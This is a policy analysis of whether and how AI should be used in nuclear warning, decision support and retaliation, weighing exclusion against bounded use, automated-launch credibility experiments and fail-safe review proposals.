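Almost nobody in this debate wants AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed it, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who think the United States needs its own version of the Soviet "Dead Hand". People disagree mainly about AI's role in the work that comes before a launch order, especially assessing warnings and advising the president.

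### Excluding opaque models

The strictest view is that governments should keep models whose reasoning people cannot follow out of warning assessment and decision support until the models are reliable and explainable. Matlin comes close to this view by demanding a safety case before any wargame based on language models informs crisis response. Shanahan's view that even the best models of 2025 were too brittle and opaque also supports it.

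The best argument for excluding AI is that nobody can test a model on a real nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. Suppose the simulator always spaces launches evenly in a mass attack, and the model learns to look for even spacing. It would pass every test that used the same simulator but might miss a real attack. Engineers could find the flaw if they could follow the model's reasoning. But an advanced model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and Lin points out that people generally cannot turn those numbers into rules they understand.

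However, an explainable system can still be unreliable. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from ordinary computers, not opaque models. An opaque classifier that has correctly identified thousands of real missile tests and space launches may deserve more trust than a readable program with a short record. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest for forecasts of an adversary's intentions and for recommendations, because there is little to test these outputs against and an explanation might be the only check.

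### Lin's principles and bounded use

Lin would admit AI to limited tasks under human judgement. He offers policymakers five principles:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command and control. A leader who receives a confident recommendation from a fully automated chain is formally in the loop but has nothing else to go on.
2. The risks of AI depend on a country's nuclear posture. A false warning is more dangerous to a country with silo-based missiles that it might launch on warning.
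3. States are very unlikely to agree on limits, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs, and a cheat could disguise the code.
4. Each state can still reduce the risks from its own AI by restraining itself.
5. AI can strengthen human control. It could flag staff whose finances, drinking or conduct make them unfit to work with nuclear weapons, or help guards recognise an authorised person by their walk.

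Under the fourth principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. He gives only scattered examples, so most entries below are interpretations.

| Condition | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Recognising a missile launch | Proposing strike options in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| A similar commercial use exists | Yes | Partly, such as spotting wildfires by satellite | Hardly |
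| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes at most | Sometimes |
| A clear truth exists to check against | Yes | Yes, for tests and space launches | No |
| The work can continue without the AI | Yes | Yes, if crews still see the sensor data | Yes, if the prepared options remain |
| Something can limit the worst failure | Yes | A radar check, if there is time | Mainly the president's refusal |

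Lin says the conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should consider them together and be warier of a use that meets fewer of them. This is sensible, but simply counting conditions could mislead. The use of AI behind the false report about the Chinese ship would have met most of them. Chatbots that summarise documents are a common commercial product, the analyst had time to review the answer and could have checked it against the ship's manifest, and analysts could have done the work without AI. The report still nearly led to a boarding because nobody reviewed it until the last moment. A better condition would be that somebody must review the output and has the evidence to do so.

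Shanahan, quoted by Peters (2026) in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that AI might be stabilising in certain contexts, but judges that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in launches, probably outweigh the benefits. A mistaken launch cannot be undone, so it seems reasonable that anyone proposing such uses of AI should have to prove them safe.

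In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) wants AI used in early warning, provided that officials can always check its conclusions against independent sources and the warning system still works if the AI fails. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, offers similar options and suggests starting with maintenance, logistics, sorting satellite images and finding weaknesses in software.

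### What exclusion would cost

Keeping AI out of nuclear tasks could mean missing chances to prevent mistakes that people and older computers make. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads across the country without knowing they were on board. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official, writes in an essay for the Federation's report that AI might help prevent such errors in handling weapons. He also thinks better image analysis could prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The strike on the school in Minab shows that AI-assisted targeting can go wrong in the same way when the data are out of date.

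Long argues that AI could help with early warning by comparing sensor readings with records of past launches and adding intelligence on the adversary's readiness. He accepts that it might raise false alarms but, without giving error rates, thinks the added risk is modest because today's assessment is already semi-automated.

Adding intelligence about readiness to the software's estimate could also lead an officer to count it twice. Suppose reports that the adversary has put its missiles on alert raise the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The hypothetical satellite alarm then raises it to about 50 per cent, and that figure appears on the screen. An officer who does not know that the software has already counted the reports might multiply the odds by 100 again and conclude that an attack is 99 per cent likely. To prevent this, the system would have to show its estimate with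 and without the reports.

Horowitz makes a broader case against alarm. He argues that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal errors that software might avoid, and that recognising a launch faster could give leaders longer to think. He also argues that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, so they have little reason to hand early warning over to software they cannot validate. The Patriot system is a counterexample, because the Army taught its crews to trust it despite known faults.

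Peters, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, goes furthest in supporting AI as an adviser. He opposes letting AI choose military action, but wants planners to use AI models of Chinese leaders to forecast how China would react to an American strike. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. If AI models can predict such reactions better than people can, he concludes, it is "irresponsible not to use them".

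The argument is sound if its condition holds, but nobody knows whether it does. Ten similar crises without a nuclear strike would not refute a 10 per cent forecast, because if the forecast were right, ten crises in a row would still pass without a strike about 35 per cent of the time. Planners could still use such a model to find reactions they had overlooked, provided they ignored the percentages, and this would keep much of the benefit Peters wants.

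### Whether the line between informing and deciding can hold

Long describes how a decision aid could become an adviser in small steps. The president's black book could move to a tablet, then gain three-dimensional displays and links to databases. The software might then infer what the president was trying to find out, and finally recommend courses of action, with the arguments for and against each. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably add risk.

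One defensible limit is to keep AI from ranking or removing options, because ranking them requires a view of which disaster would be worse. Strict exclusion would also rule out any assessment by an opaque model. Peters would allow more, since the commander he describes asks the model which strike is most likely to end the war.

None of these limits will work if staff procedures turn an assessment into an instruction. Major Hale's software only estimated the chance of an attack, but she had orders to pass on any warning above 90 per cent, so the score determined whether she did. A government that wants software only to inform its officers must also regulate the procedures for using it, and should not require anyone to report an attack because a score has passed a threshold.

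The line can also become unclear after the president has decided. Long imagines AI that reassigns targets during a strike. If one missile fails at launch, the software finds another, works out which target that would leave uncovered and assesses whether the change is worthwhile. He places this among the riskier uses, even if a president has authorised the software to do it, because the attack that takes place might differ somewhat from the one the president ordered.

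### Whether a ban would only move AI elsewhere

A ban limited to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would still leave AI in the intelligence that feeds it, which is Shanahan's worry. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes AI as a general-purpose technology already embedded in intelligence analysis, military planning and cyber operations. The ban could make matters worse if officers assumed that all the information they received was free of AI.

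Bounded use has the same weakness, because tools built for one task get used for others. An Air Force maintenance program that predicts which missiles are likely to fail would also be useful to planners deciding which missiles to assign to the most important targets. Its predictions would then affect war plans as well as repair schedules, although nobody had tested them for that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "function creep" and wants tools to be retested, reviewed again and reauthorized before they are used for more sensitive tasks.

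An exclusion rule can work for software because somebody has to install it, but it can't stop people from copying a sentence from a report. For reports, the kind of disclosure Shanahan wants has to stay with the claim wherever it is copied. Exclusion is still useful because it would keep an untested model from raising the alarm directly, when people would have only minutes to find the error. They usually have more time to catch a mistake in an intelligence report.

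### Where the saved time goes

Higgins thinks AI should create time for better decisions, not rush them, whereas Cotton told the Senate that AI would speed decisions up. Whether a faster system leads to more thought or a quicker decision depends partly on what sets the deadline.

During a missile attack, the missiles' flight time sets the president's deadline, so any minute that software saves is another minute to decide, unless checking the output uses it up or officials choose to act sooner. Conventional wars often have no fixed deadline, and each side gains by moving first, so commanders will probably use the saved time to act faster. Horowitz warns that this pressure for speed could spread to nuclear forces, because a government that fears losing a fast war in days may prepare to launch on warning or let lower-ranking commanders decide whether to launch.

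A panellist at the Federation's meeting argued that delay can prevent escalation, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and gives both sides time for restraint. Excluding AI would preserve some of this slowness, but it would not lengthen the ten minutes that a president might have now. If AI saved some minutes, a government could reserve them for deliberation in its procedures, for example by requiring radar confirmation that there was previously no time to wait for. Removing the silo-based missiles, which Lin mentions without taking a side, would probably relieve the time pressure more than any software, since they are the main reason for it.

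### If a rival does not follow

The fear of falling behind is a weak reason to use AI in warning assessment. If Russia used faster software to assess American launches, its missiles would not reach the United States any sooner. If that software were flawed, it would endanger both countries, and equally flawed American software would add to the danger.

The fear is better founded when a rival uses AI to find submarines or mobile missiles. A country that doubts its forces would survive a first strike has more reason to launch early, and Lin sees no way to verify an agreement against such uses. Horowitz is less worried, because an attacker would have to find nearly all the mobile missiles at once and hit them before they moved, and submarines would be hard to track with sensors across an ocean. Either way, quieter submarines, decoys or more mobile missiles would be a better answer than automating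 warning assessment, which would not make a country's forces harder to find.

Horowitz expects countries to take more risks with AI the less confident they are that they could strike back after an attack. If he is right, the countries that feel most vulnerable are the most likely to ignore a ban, and threatening them may make them less willing to comply. He offers this as a theory because there is almost no evidence yet to test it.

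The disadvantage of excluding AI is greatest in planning and intelligence for conventional war, where a slower military might lose. This is another reason to apply the strictest rules to a few nuclear tasks rather than to everything connected with them.

### Automating retaliation to make a threat believable

Automated retaliation raises a different problem, which is that a leader might want it precisely because it removes human control. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back is hard to believe, since carrying it out could be suicidal. Automation could make the threat more believable because the system would retaliate even then. A leader who hands over the decision gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

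Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether this would work in *Delegating Destruction*. Their British participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

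| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

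(Their magazine article puts the public's increase in belief at over 13 points and describes a sample of more than 1,000, so it is probably reporting the second survey.)

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin in each version. The second survey used milder wording, leaving out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

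The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain about a computer that nobody can bargain with, or thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters. Another possibility is that some MPs answered differently because they saw the contrast between the two versions, since each MP read both while members of the public read only one. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten people in a group of 117.

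The experiment shows that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective when people know the system is real. A real government would first have to convince its enemy of that, but it could not safely reveal the software and would have an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a believable chance that the system is real may be enough, especially if the leader is losing a war or distrusts his generals. Long adds that a dictator without a trusted successor might be tempted by an AI copy of his own judgement.

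The feature that makes the threat believable also makes a false alarm deadly. Suppose the Russian system, like the hypothetical satellites, gave a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days, and Putin left it on for a 30-day crisis. It would have about a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If NATO copied it, the combined risk would be nearly 6 per cent. Hackers could raise the risk further. Schwartz and Horowitz urge NATO countries not to build such systems, whatever bargaining power they might offer.

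One proposal is a binding international ban on automated launch, although its proponents accept that verification might be impossible. The ban would still be useful against a country that threatens others with such a system, because the country has to announce the system to frighten anyone. The announcement would violate the agreement's purpose whether or not the system existed, and other states could respond with sanctions. A secret system meant only to guarantee retaliation would be much harder to detect.

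### Who would approve or refuse a system

A fail-safe review examines a country's nuclear forces for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews, according to Berghofer (2025) in *Guarding the unthinkable*. An independent commission did the first between 1990 and 1992. Andreasen (2024) writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that it produced more than 50 steps, and Berghofer credits it with leading the Navy to add coded locks to its Trident missiles.

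The second review, which Congress required in a 2022 defence law, covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning and attack assessment systems. Both sets of reviewers had access to secrets but did not belong to the organisations they examined. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that the second review ended in 2024 and that Congress has been briefed. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that there had been no briefing. The Initiative is probably right, since it helped bring the review about, though the briefing may have come after she wrote. The government has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at AI.

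In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of reviews that cover AI. She argues that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and that both assumptions may now be unsafe. Her organisation has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. France's own system of government control separates the people responsible for security from those who would carry out an order, but French officials tend to reject the term "fail-safe". The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a statement by former ministers, officers and diplomats, stresses that a country can strengthen its safeguards without a treaty or verification, and without waiting for its rivals.

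The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes examining particular AI systems in more detail. Five defence and nuclear bodies would jointly write the rules, including STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply them by measuring how often a model invents facts when it works with realistic military data, observing how operators use it when tired or distracted, and attacking both the model and its operators to see how they fail.

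| | Fail-safe review | Proposed risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Outsiders with access to secrets | STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office |
| What they examine | The whole nuclear system | Particular uses of AI |
| Adopted? | Twice in the United States, but no public AI-specific review | No public sign of it |

In March 2026 the Federation still listed a special testing regime for nuclear AI as an option for the government. Its earlier proposal has a serious weakness, because STRATCOM would help write the rules, apply them and then use the systems that passed. Fail-safe reviewers are more independent, but the two American reviews were more than 30 years apart, which is far too long for software.

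The two approaches would work better together. For example, if software merged satellite and radar data into one assessment, internal testers would measure its errors and its effect on crews. Outside reviewers would check the testers' work and ask whether the software had removed an independent source of warning. The reviewers could recommend approving the software for advisory use if officers still saw each sensor's data separately, and rejecting it if the merged assessment replaced those data.

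Someone would then have to act on the recommendation. The proposal would give DARPA and the AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior defence and energy officials that endorses military requirements. The council could then decline to endorse an unsafe system. If it endorsed the system anyway, Congress could refuse to pay for it.
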